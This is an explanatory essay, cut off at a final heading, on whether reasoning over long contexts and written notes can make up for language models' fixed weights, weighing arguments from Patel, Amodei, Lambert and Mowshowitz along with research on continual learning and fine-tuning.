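# Can chain-of-thought reasoning make up for a model's inability to learn on the fly?

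## What a trained language model can still learn

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one word piece, or token, at a time. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the units it feeds. Developers normally fix the weights before release, so a user can spend a whole day explaining a task to the model without changing them.

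People change as they learn a job. Researchers disagree about whether a model must also change, or whether it can do the job by reasoning carefully about the text in its context window.

### How the weights get their values

A model's weights start out random. A training algorithm feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, this usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning,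 in which the model produces its own answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

Developers have practical reasons for stopping there. If a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could push it towards racist output, and enough well-meant corrections would probably erode its original training, according to *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an explainer from the news site Transformer. Safety testing also assumes a fixed model, since testers examine one snapshot before release and take the results to hold for every later user, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). Training and running separate weights for each customer also costs money.

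The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new can abruptly lose what it could do before. The same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment that reduces the error on new examples also disturbs old abilities, and nothing in the new examples corrects for this. Networks that forget one task while training on another can typically do both if they train on the two together, as *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes, so lack of capacity is usually not the cause. Developers therefore mix older material into new training runs. There remains a trade-off between plasticity, the capacity to take in new things, and stability, the capacity to keep old ones. Holding the weights close to their former values protects stability but makes new facts harder to absorb. Sources disagree about how bad the problem still is. According to Transformer,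 forgetting is no less inevitable in modern language models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago. Andrew Lampinen disagrees in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), arguing that large pretrained models forget less and that today's training pipelines, which train a model on several very different kinds of data in turn, would fail if forgetting were as severe as it once looked. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable", according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Lampinen's argument from the pipelines is hard to rebut, but it concerns a few large and carefully blended stages, whereas a working assistant would need thousands of small updates.

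### How new information still gets in

Even when a model's weights are fixed, a user can put new information in the prompt. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and decides what text it receives, can fetch documents from a database or the web. The model can also write notes to a file, which the harness loads in a later session.

Prompt, documents and notes all end up in the same place, the context window: the text a model can take into account at once. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. (How much experience fits is a harder matter, because the stored internal representation of the context, the KV cache, grows with every token, and many harnesses replace a full context with a summary, a step called compaction.)

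Material in the context window changes what a model does next without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives an example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). When he drafts an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. He then rewrites one paragraph himself and shows the model the result, and its suggestions for the next one improve. But by the end of the session, he writes, the model has lost what it learned about his style.

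Later retraining is the remaining way for a model to learn, and the only one that changes its weights. It does not have to start from scratch, contrary to Transformer's claim. Developers routinely fine-tune released models on newer material without repeating pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. But the developer decides when to retrain the model and what material to use. Models that revise their own weights are still at the research stage. In a November 2026 experiment described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, and its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

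The dispute is partly about what "continual learning" means. The term refers to getting better over a sequence of tasks, or as the world changes, without losing earlier abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues count three mechanisms: accumulation within one context, an external store that lasts across sessions, and changes to the system's own parameters. By that definition, most chatbots with a memory feature already learn continually. Other writers reserve the term for parameter changes, a definition that almost no deployed model meets.

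### What reasoning adds

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said it was a sugar cube. A model that first wrote out its reasoning checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, found that only the coffee bean fitted, and gave that as its answer.

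Earlier models could write out a chain of thought if a user asked for it. Reasoning models are trained to do so, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and the algorithm makes the text of the better-than-average attempts more likely. Over many problems, this favours habits that lead to right answers, such as splitting a task into steps. Learning this way is slow, though. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares it to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which move lost the game.

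A model's reasoning skill comes from training and is stored in its weights, but each chain of thought is temporary text that disappears with the context window unless something saves it. The model also received no outside information between the riddle and the coffee bean. It used what its weights and the question already contained, which can be a great deal.

### An invoice on Friday

Suppose a company sets up an assistant built on such a model. On Monday the finance manager tells it that any invoice over €10,000 now needs a second signature. On Friday a supplier's invoice for €12,400 arrives.

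Without memory, Friday's session starts with a blank context. The weights still contain a lot of information about how companies pay their bills, so a reasoning model may well work out that a large payment could need another approver and ask about it, but it cannot work out the threshold. Thinking Machines make the same point about company documents in general, saying that a model of any size can only guess at what is in documents it has never seen.

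With notes, the assistant wrote a line to a file on Monday, and Friday's case is easy if that line is in the context. The difficulty is retrieving it. If the request reads "please settle what we owe the Hamburg supplier", the harness might search the notes once, using those words, which don't suggest signatures or limits. The total becomes clear only when the model opens the invoice and adds up three deliveries, after the search has ended. *Cortex* (2026) describes how retrieval can miss knowledge whose relevance becomes apparent only partway through the reasoning. Letting the model search again as it works should help, and so should loading the whole file every time, as long as it is short.

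Notes can also leave out the reason for a rule. Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary of their session didn't explain why they had made it. Rewriting text can also cause a kind of forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, on a chain of unrelated tasks. The rewritten instructions raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but further rewriting for biology questions erased nearly all of that gain. Still, a person can check, correct or delete a single record, for example by changing one number if the company raises its limit to €15,000. *Panini* (2026) stresses this advantage.

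To update the weights, the developer turns Monday's conversation into training examples and fine-tunes the model before Friday. The model then doesn't have to search for the rule, but how well it can use the rule is less certain. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or as text in the context. In one test, the facts linked fictional celebrities to descriptions, always with the name first, and the model had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost always right with the facts in context. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, worse than guessing, because it favoured names that had appeared in the answer position during training. An assistant with the same weakness might recite the signature rule but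 answer incorrectly when asked which payments a single manager may release.

The researchers partly fixed this failure by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the facts, then adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well on that test as putting the facts in context. Exact figures are another weakness, and the signature rule depends on one. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech for training new events into open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The updated models answered many questions better than models trained by rival methods, but they sometimes reproduced precise numbers, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, less accurately than a plain database lookup. Training can also damage a model's other abilities. Thinking Machines found that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on internal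 company documents made it worse at following instructions.

### Facts, skills and mistakes

Notes work well in the invoice example because the whole lesson fits in a sentence. People who speak of a gap between models and human workers often mean learning that can't be summed up so briefly.

The simplest case is a missing fact, such as the signature limit or anything that happened after training ended. A capable model can usually use the fact if it is in the context.

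A missing skill is different, because the person who has it often cannot write it down. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who lets each student make one attempt, sends the student away at the first mistake, and gives written instructions to the next student. He argues that nobody would learn the saxophone that way, yet users have to teach language models that way. The analogy is strongest for physical skills. Lampinen and colleagues have some preliminary evidence against it for procedures made of text. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, and the model applied them to new combinations better from examples in its context than after fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

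A model can also fail to improve from its own mistakes. Suppose nobody at the company states the rule. The controller reverses a large payment on Tuesday and another on Wednesday, but lets a small one through on Thursday. A new employee would soon suspect a limit. A reasoning model could easily infer one too if it had all three events in its context, but something has to store the events, bring them together, and retain the conclusion for the following week. *Continual Learning Bench* tests this with tasks that share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy or the layout of a codebase, which only a stateful system (one that carries experience from task to task) can discover.

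A remedy for one of these failings may do little for another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on new domains, changed facts and slow drift in noisy data. It also tested some of them on tasks that build on an agent's own earlier actions. No method did well on every kind of task. Fine-tuning that tied the model to its own earlier outputs accumulated knowledge across unrelated domains but did poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did better on changed facts but poorly on stock-market data, where the reward was mostly noise. The comparisons on domains, facts and drift all used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, so they don't show how much reasoning would have helped.

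Reasoning alone cannot make up for lost experience, since no amount of thought recovers a figure the system no longer holds. The serious question is whether a model with fixed weights that can reason at length, search, and read and write notes would perform as well in a job lasting months as the same model would if its weights also learned from the experience. Patel describes the optimists' view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Employers often say that a new hire needs six months to become useful, and the optimists suggest that those six months might fit into the context window.

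Whether chain-of-thought reasoning can make up for fixed weights depends on how much a model can work out from unfamiliar material in its context, and on whether the context or notes can hold months of experience without losing details that later matter. It also depends on whether models with such records improve with practice, which having the records doesn't guarantee. Fixed weights are a handicap only if changing them would work better. That depends on how well training can store a new fact or skill in a form the model can use freely, and on how much it damages the model's other knowledge and skills.

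## The case that reasoning over a long context is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI can have most of its economic impact even if its weights stay fixed after release. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that two things developers already have "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning many AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners.

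One of them is broad training. Amodei points out that a trained model already knows more than he does about samurai history, baseball and low-pass filters, and he thinks this breadth alone might make models better than people at everything. A model with that much background has less to learn when it starts a job.

The other is in-context learning, which he describes as a slightly weaker and more short-term version of how people learn at work. A million tokens is a lot of material, he argues, since a person would need days or weeks to read it. (Reading time is a generous measure. In Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, the research group estimates that a million tokens hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots.)

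Amodei wasn't sure that training and context would be enough. He expected them to cover a large fraction of the distance but said there may be gaps. Anthropic was also working on continual learning. One of its ideas was to lengthen the context, which Amodei regards as an engineering problem because developers have to train models on longer inputs and find room in memory for the KV cache. Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems". So he expects lasting learning to arrive and to be useful, but he thinks AI could have its largest effects before then.

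### The codebase as a memory

Patel tested this view with the example of his video editors, who learn over many months what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to trade one against the other. He asked Amodei when a model would be able to do the same. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable system would look at the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, go through the history of edits, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. On this account, research would replace the editor's six months of experience. The main obstacle Amodei saw was computer use, meaning the ability to operate a computer through its screen as a person does.

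Patel was not satisfied, because picking the best clips from a transcript needs no computer use. Models were already doing it at about seven out of ten, but he had no way to help them get better, as he could with an employee.

Amodei answered with the example of programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of the main complaints about it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because a codebase is an external memory that holds what earlier programmers worked out. He wasn't sure how many other jobs have anything like it, and he thought it was why coding agents had improved so fast.

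Amodei accepted the description but drew the opposite conclusion. If reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have to learn on the job, then reading has replaced that learning. A new employee might take six months to understand the code, while the model "just did it in the context".

This is a good answer for code, because the record is nearly complete and the model can run the program to check its understanding. But it doesn't settle the case of the video editor. A history of edits shows each cut but usually not the reason for it, which the editor may have learned from a passing remark. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Amodei but finds Patel's comparison reasonably apt. Programmers and earlier models wrote things down in the code, while people in other fields mostly haven't. He thinks they could start,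 but that would only capture knowledge that people can put into words.

### The laboratories' bet

Amodei's position depends on models learning quickly from whatever lands in their context. The leading laboratories are betting that more training will bring this about. Patel doubts the bet, but he states it in a strong form in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. It runs roughly as follows:

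1. Models learn very inefficiently in training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.
2. Reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different simulated settings, teaches general problem-solving. That includes making progress on an open-ended task for weeks in spite of errors and ambiguity.
3. A model with this ability learns fast within a session, and speed within a session is what matters to the user.
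4. If a session can hold months of experience, nothing in it has to go back into the weights.

Both sides accept that models learn less efficiently than people. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. Amodei calls the gap a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. He thinks it is a mistake to compare training only with what a person learns in life. A human brain starts with a great deal of structure from evolution, whereas a network starts from random weights, so training also has to provide some of that structure. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

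Patel asked Amodei why laboratories pay for simulated versions of Slack or a web browser if the resulting model can learn such tools on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. He drew a comparison with OpenAI's early language models, which he saw first-hand. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction, and did badly on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression without having been taught to. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as it spreads from maths competitions to code and then many other tasks.

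The claim about general problem-solving is the most open to doubt. Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all went through its checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites, which is slow. Patel expects AI to get good at building these, and computer use to improve a lot as a result. But nobody can build an imitation of an election or a court case that gives trustworthy results, and the real ones take months and happen once. Whatever a model knows about winning them must therefore carry over from other training. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether a model with endless practice on replayable tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice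 about the 1948 Senate race in Texas than Johnson's own judgement.

Patel also sees a hint against the bet in a remark by Amodei. Asked why models get worse as their contexts fill up, Amodei suggested that a developer may train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones. If so, Patel reasons, skill at short tasks doesn't fully transfer to long ones, which makes it hard to see how office exercises would prepare a model to build a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

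Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. But *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an August 2026 essay, argues that developers have put great effort into making reinforcement learning generalise in this way without large gains so far, and that even within software engineering the models' judgement is worse than an intern's in many areas.

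In newer experiments, reported in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss 2026), Romain Froger and colleagues found that agents became less reliable when nothing reset the session between tasks. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks made the agents more reliable, and the improvement carried over to new settings without further training, which is the kind of transfer the laboratories need. The result also suggests that practice on separate tasks had not been enough, and that developers may have to train agents directly for long periods of continuous work, in much longer training runs. Epoch AI counts the length of such runs among the main obstacles, because if a training attempt lasts weeks, researchers also wait weeks to find out whether a new method works.

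### What reasoning adds to reading

A model can learn from examples in its context without writing any reasoning, but optimists expect much more from a model that reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains why in *Interconnects*. He describes current reasoning models as a combination of thinking, searching and acting. Searching gives a model current information that its fixed weights lack. Acting, for example by running code, lets it check its ideas against real results. Search and code execution existed before reasoning models, but Lambert credits long chains of thought with making both far more useful.

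Suppose nobody tells the invoice assistant the €10,000 rule, and it has only the controller's reversals to go on. A model that continues the pattern might hold back the next large invoice. A reasoning model can guess that there is a limit and search last year's payments for it. It finds that the controller passed one of €9,800 and sent back one of €10,150, and concludes that the limit lies between them. If it then finds an approved payment of €14,000, it has to explain that too, and may discover that it had a second signature. Finally, it asks the finance manager to confirm the rule and writes the answer in its notes, with the reason. The assistant has turned a few events into a rule it can use next month, without any change to its weights.

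Epoch AI points out that reasoning models can sometimes notice and correct their own errors in a chain of thought, and that a correction may help with later problems if it stays in the context. It also suggests that a model could use idle time to connect recent experience with what it has already recorded. Reinforcement learning has already made models better at using their contexts, and Epoch AI suggests it could make this process much more efficient.

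Anthropic has tried something close to this. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian news report from November, describes tests on the video game Pokémon Red. After about ten thousand steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had filled more than 400 files with nearly a million characters of notes and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, had ten files totaling a little over 40,000 characters and had won four badges. Its notes covered navigation strategies, lessons and current goals, and left out anything it could read off the screen. The newer model is better at nearly everything, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from the notes.

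In another, more informative Pokémon test, the model had noted the wrong location for a building, and because it relied on its notes, it kept getting lost and running into the same obstacle. During an offline review, the system compared the notes with the original game log, found the mistake and corrected the file. The model then reached the next town. The system learned from failure by reasoning over a record, which worked only because the original log still existed.

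Portfolio also reports on much larger collections. Anthropic gave its system some 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless, about 420 million tokens, which is far more than any context window holds. Over 128 sessions, the system turned them into a wiki of linked pages. With the wiki, the model's score on a 25-question test rose from 13% to 48%. In a separate experiment with documents on mergers and acquisitions, Claude answered 87% of the questions that drew on several sources when it used its own wiki, and 73% when it searched the documents directly. Organising material in advance clearly helps. But even with the wiki, the model got about half the questions about Stainless wrong, more than one would expect from a new employee who had settled in. Neither experiment included a model trained on the same documents.

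Training can improve a model's ability to use notes. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the AI company Engram gave a model a fixed set of good notes and a carefully tuned prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. An optimist can take this as support for the idea that the weights can hold the general skill of using notes while the notes hold the particulars. But Engram had to change the weights to get these gains, and frontier models with the same notes did worse than the trained models.

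Epoch AI concedes several problems. It accepts that a text summary may not preserve tacit knowledge, and suggests using far larger contexts or a trained KV cache, which stores experience more densely than words do. Models can also lose track of what they are doing well before their context window is full. On Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business, some models began acting erratically and lost large sums while they still had plenty of room. Ordinary users see a milder form of this when a model keeps returning to earlier mistakes in a long chat, and they give up and start a new one. Long contexts can also be expensive. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but chose not to release it because it cost too much to run.

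### Lambert's and Mowshowitz's replies to Patel

Much of this debate began with Patel's June 2025 essay, which called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. Lambert's August reply, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, calls the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that models are already very good at inferring things from context, but hardly anyone gives them that context. He would have the model research all of a person's recent work before attempting a task, rather than give a single answer to a prompt, as Patel had been asking it to do.

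His example is his own newsletter. Everything he had published there came to roughly 500,000 tokens, by a model's estimate, which would have fitted into an existing context window, though he had never tried it. He expects that if somebody also labelled each post with its topic and how well it did with readers, a model could easily make useful suggestions about the next one.

Lambert also objects to judging AI against human workers. He compares AI to aviation, where designers no longer try to build a bird, and says the industry is now turning the Wright brothers' machine into a 737. He thinks language model systems will learn continually, though not the way people do, through "more context and more horsepower". *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found in July 2026 that most of the field had also come to treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

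He cites rapid progress on ARC-AGI as evidence that reasoning strengthens in-context learning. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a model must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so progress on it is good evidence of fast learning. But because each puzzle is small and self-contained, success doesn't show that a model can build up an understanding of a job over half a year.

Lambert concedes more than his tone suggests. He agrees that without memory features and connections to people's work, the language models of 2025 were "hopeless" at continual learning. AI companies still had to find out how best to retrieve the right material, and a year later this remained clumsy. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory for regularly adding an irrelevant fact about the user at the end of an answer. Lambert also doubts that better context would produce what AI companies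 call superintelligence, because work such as original biological research requires behaviour that models must first learn in training. In an earlier post, *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he even described learning from experience by updating parameters as a crucial missing piece, especially for anyone who wants AI to have all of a human's intellectual skills. He doesn't share that goal, so this view is consistent with his case for long context.

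In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Mowshowitz goes through Patel's examples one at a time. He suggests that Patel's saxophone teacher might succeed if the written instructions could run to millions of tokens, the students could build tools, and the teacher could send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as necessary. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. As he half admits, that changes the task somewhat, because the skill would be in the program and not in the language model itself.

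Mowshowitz suggests that Patel could collect examples of his rewriting and load them at the start of each session, so that his style isn't lost between sessions. To stop Claude Code from undoing an optimisation, Patel could explain the reason for it in a comment next to the code, where the model will see it whenever it considers a change. Mowshowitz thought the comments should work but didn't yet know whether they did.

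Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates how much time and money it takes to train people. Many employees lose money for their employer for years, and after their first degree, American doctors spend four years in medical school and about as long in residency. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours on his tools. A company that spent as much on adapting a model to one job as it spends on training a person might get much further. This is a fair criticism of Patel's comparison, but some of the methods Mowshowitz would spend the money on, such as periodic fine-tuning and small trainable additions to the model, change weights. He is arguing that existing techniques are enough, and only part of that argument depends on context.

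The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raises another doubt about Patel's diagnosis. He argued in 2025 that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. At autonomous programming, he said, they couldn't match a person given three hours, mainly because they were poor agents or got confused. If he was right, better reasoning would help for a while even without progress on lasting learning. The lack of learning could then become more noticeable as the other weaknesses disappear.

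By February 2026, Mowshowitz was saying of continual learning that "we don't need it as such". He claimed to know an easy solution but declined to name it, so the claim can't be assessed. He also asked what would become of learning on the fly if the model resets every two months. Notes have an advantage here, because a new model can read its predecessor's files, whereas lessons stored in the old model's weights would generally have to be trained into the new one.

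Mowshowitz still concedes that continual learning isn't solved. In answer to the video-editor question, he bets that Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, could do most of the job's tasks if Patel first spent six months giving it as much attention as he would give a new editor. It would need copious notes on Patel's preferences and, for now, continual human supervision. A new editor also needs supervision, but less each month, and Patel would gain little from the model unless its need for correction fell in the same way.

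## The case that models must keep learning in their weights

A new employee needs less supervision each month because corrections change how the employee works. Patel, Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, all want AI to learn in a similar way, though for different reasons. Much of their argument applies to any system that fails to learn from experience, whatever it uses for memory. Anyone who thinks the learning must happen in the weights also has to explain why a model with fixed weights, a large context and good notes couldn't do the same job.

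### The editor after six months

In June 2025 Patel rated models five out of ten at tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him. These are short tasks that involve only language, so they should suit a language model. He complained that the models stayed at five, whereas his video editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of the job.

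Rewording a model's instructions achieved little. Reinforcement learning could improve the model, but someone would have to turn each subtask into suitable exercises. He also imagined a model that would take general feedback, invent its own practice problems and train on them. This sounded very hard to him, and he didn't know how well it would work across different kinds of tasks and feedback.

Patel uses the saxophone analogy to show that written instructions can't replace practice. But as Mowshowitz suggested in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a later session could start with paragraphs Patel has rewritten instead of instructions. So the essay makes a good case for learning that lasts, but a weaker one for putting it in the weights. Patel was more definite a year later, writing in a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that he doesn't think a model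 can accumulate new skills by passing itself notes. He again used the saxophone analogy to support this.

Still, the video editor example has held up well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". Models' reasoning had improved greatly over seventeen months, but he still didn't have the editor he wanted, which counts against the view that better reasoning alone is enough. But this is one employer's judgement, and a model might fall short as an editor for other reasons, such as the amount of data in video. Patel estimates that an hour of it takes up about a million tokens.

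### Why train skills in advance?

Patel made the argument behind this question in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, two months before he asked Amodei about simulated versions of Slack. Laboratories were paying an industry to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do any human job is not close.

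He found the same pattern in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But the software learns so slowly that companies have to collect demonstrations from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are worth hiring. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist makes many other small judgements that are just as specific to her workplace. Nobody would build a training pipeline for each one, but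 a person can learn them from colleagues' comments.

His either-or argument is weaker than his example. A company that hires quick learners may still run training courses, because it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have everyone work it out alone. Patel accepts this for using browsers and terminals but says people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast newsletter gave the same answer as the laboratories, that varied practice might teach models how to learn, and proposed testing this by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster in use, without further training.

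A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that a large group of AI agents could make up for slow learning by organising their own training. If the agents noticed they were bad at something, they could build training environments, collect data from tens of thousands of copies at work and update the model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still acquire the skill sooner. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

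In December 2025, Patel also found it "super implausible" that laboratories could first automate AI research and let the automated researchers solve learning, because those researchers would lack learning abilities that children have. He has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and to use that ability to overcome its other weaknesses. He still thinks current models learn badly on the job, but no longer takes this as a sign that powerful AI is far off.

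The macrophage example is about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner learns from a given amount of experience. The biologist would want a model that could tell the cells apart after seeing twenty labelled slides rather than 20,000, and she wouldn't care whether it learned from them in its context or by updating its weights.

### Experience that comes only once

Patel's June 2026 argument builds on his point that developers can't turn elections or court cases into tasks for a model to replay. Nobody can rerun one with a single decision changed, which is the comparison a training algorithm uses to separate the actions that helped from those that made no difference. A founder, likewise, has one company and a few ambiguous signs to learn from. Patel concludes that a learner in this position must be very sample-efficient.

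This is a strong argument about the limits of training before release, but it favors in-context learning over weight updates. In the same essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel concedes that a developer who moves learning into the weights has to "give up on in-context learning's sample efficiency". His example is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Cursor updates Tab's weights from use, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits programmers accept. Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions don't supply enough data. With present methods, then, a candidate with a single campaign to learn from would do better with a model that reads the campaign's records than with one that trains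 on them.

A model might get around the problem by practising in simulation. Patel cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice after two hours on an Atari game new to both. For every move in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games internally. A model that could simulate its surroundings this well could practise for an event that happens only once. Patel calls the idea speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

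Others doubt that AI needs skills that can't be rehearsed to have its largest effects. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it. Those abilities wouldn't make the system a good campaign manager, but they might mean that the skills it lacks matter less than Patel's examples suggest.

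### A cache that cannot grow for ever

Even if models learn efficiently in context, Patel objects that keeping everything there would make the KV cache too big. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights occupy. Training compresses far more. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the cache uses.

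This large ratio measures storage rather than information. Llama 3 picks each token from a list of roughly 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits. Nearly all of the cache consists of intermediate results that the model can compute again from the text, which takes up little disk space. Because the cache grows with the text, keeping months of experience in context all at once takes a lot of memory. A system can still store the record on disk and load the relevant part, provided it has a way to find that part.

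The cache itself can also be compressed. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) trains a much smaller cache for a long document in advance. It adjusts the cache's stored vectors by gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts weights, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The training takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when many requests concern the same material. So experience can be compressed without going into the weights, though not by reasoning alone.

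More fundamentally, Patel argues that compression improves understanding. People forget most of the details of their working lives and keep intuitions and a general picture. Patel mentions the rare people who can recall random tables of numbers years later, and he says that retaining so much detail impairs their grasp of abstractions and metaphors. If he is right, even an unlimited context would be the wrong place to store long experience, because a learner that can look everything up has no need to find patterns.

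Pre-training is good evidence for this. A network has only a fraction of a bit to store each token, so it can't memorise most of its text and has to learn regularities instead. NVIDIA describes a method that applies the same principle after release. The model keeps training on the text in its context as it reads, which stores the important content in its weights and keeps the computation per token constant. This simple method became highly effective once the researchers also changed the original training to prepare the model for such updates.

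In the fictional-celebrity experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, however, the model generalised better from facts in its context than from the same facts after fine-tuning, which counts against Patel's argument. The results are compatible if compression helps mainly when a learner has many examples of the same regularity, which pre-training provides and a week at work usually doesn't. A model can also compress experience in words, as the invoice assistant did when it turned several reversals into one rule. The case for learning in the weights is therefore strongest for skills that depend on too many fine distinctions to write down or to illustrate with a few examples. Video editing may well be such a skill, but Patel's experience with his editors doesn't establish that it is.

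He adds that humans don't learn by storing experience in a growing cache, since people have no separate memory that gets bigger throughout life. The comparison only partly supports him, because the brain does have separate systems for fast and slow learning. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly, rather like an artificial network. But both learn by changing connections between neurons, so we can't conclude from the brain that a fast memory made of text would work as well.

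Patel also argues that failing to learn from deployment is wasteful. He estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users. None of that work improves the models, even though it reveals what organisations need and where the models go wrong. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* builds its case for Sutton on the same premise, that most of the computation used on a language model happens in deployment. This is a good reason for a company to want models that learn from deployment, even if fixed models could do every job adequately.

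### A world bigger than any model

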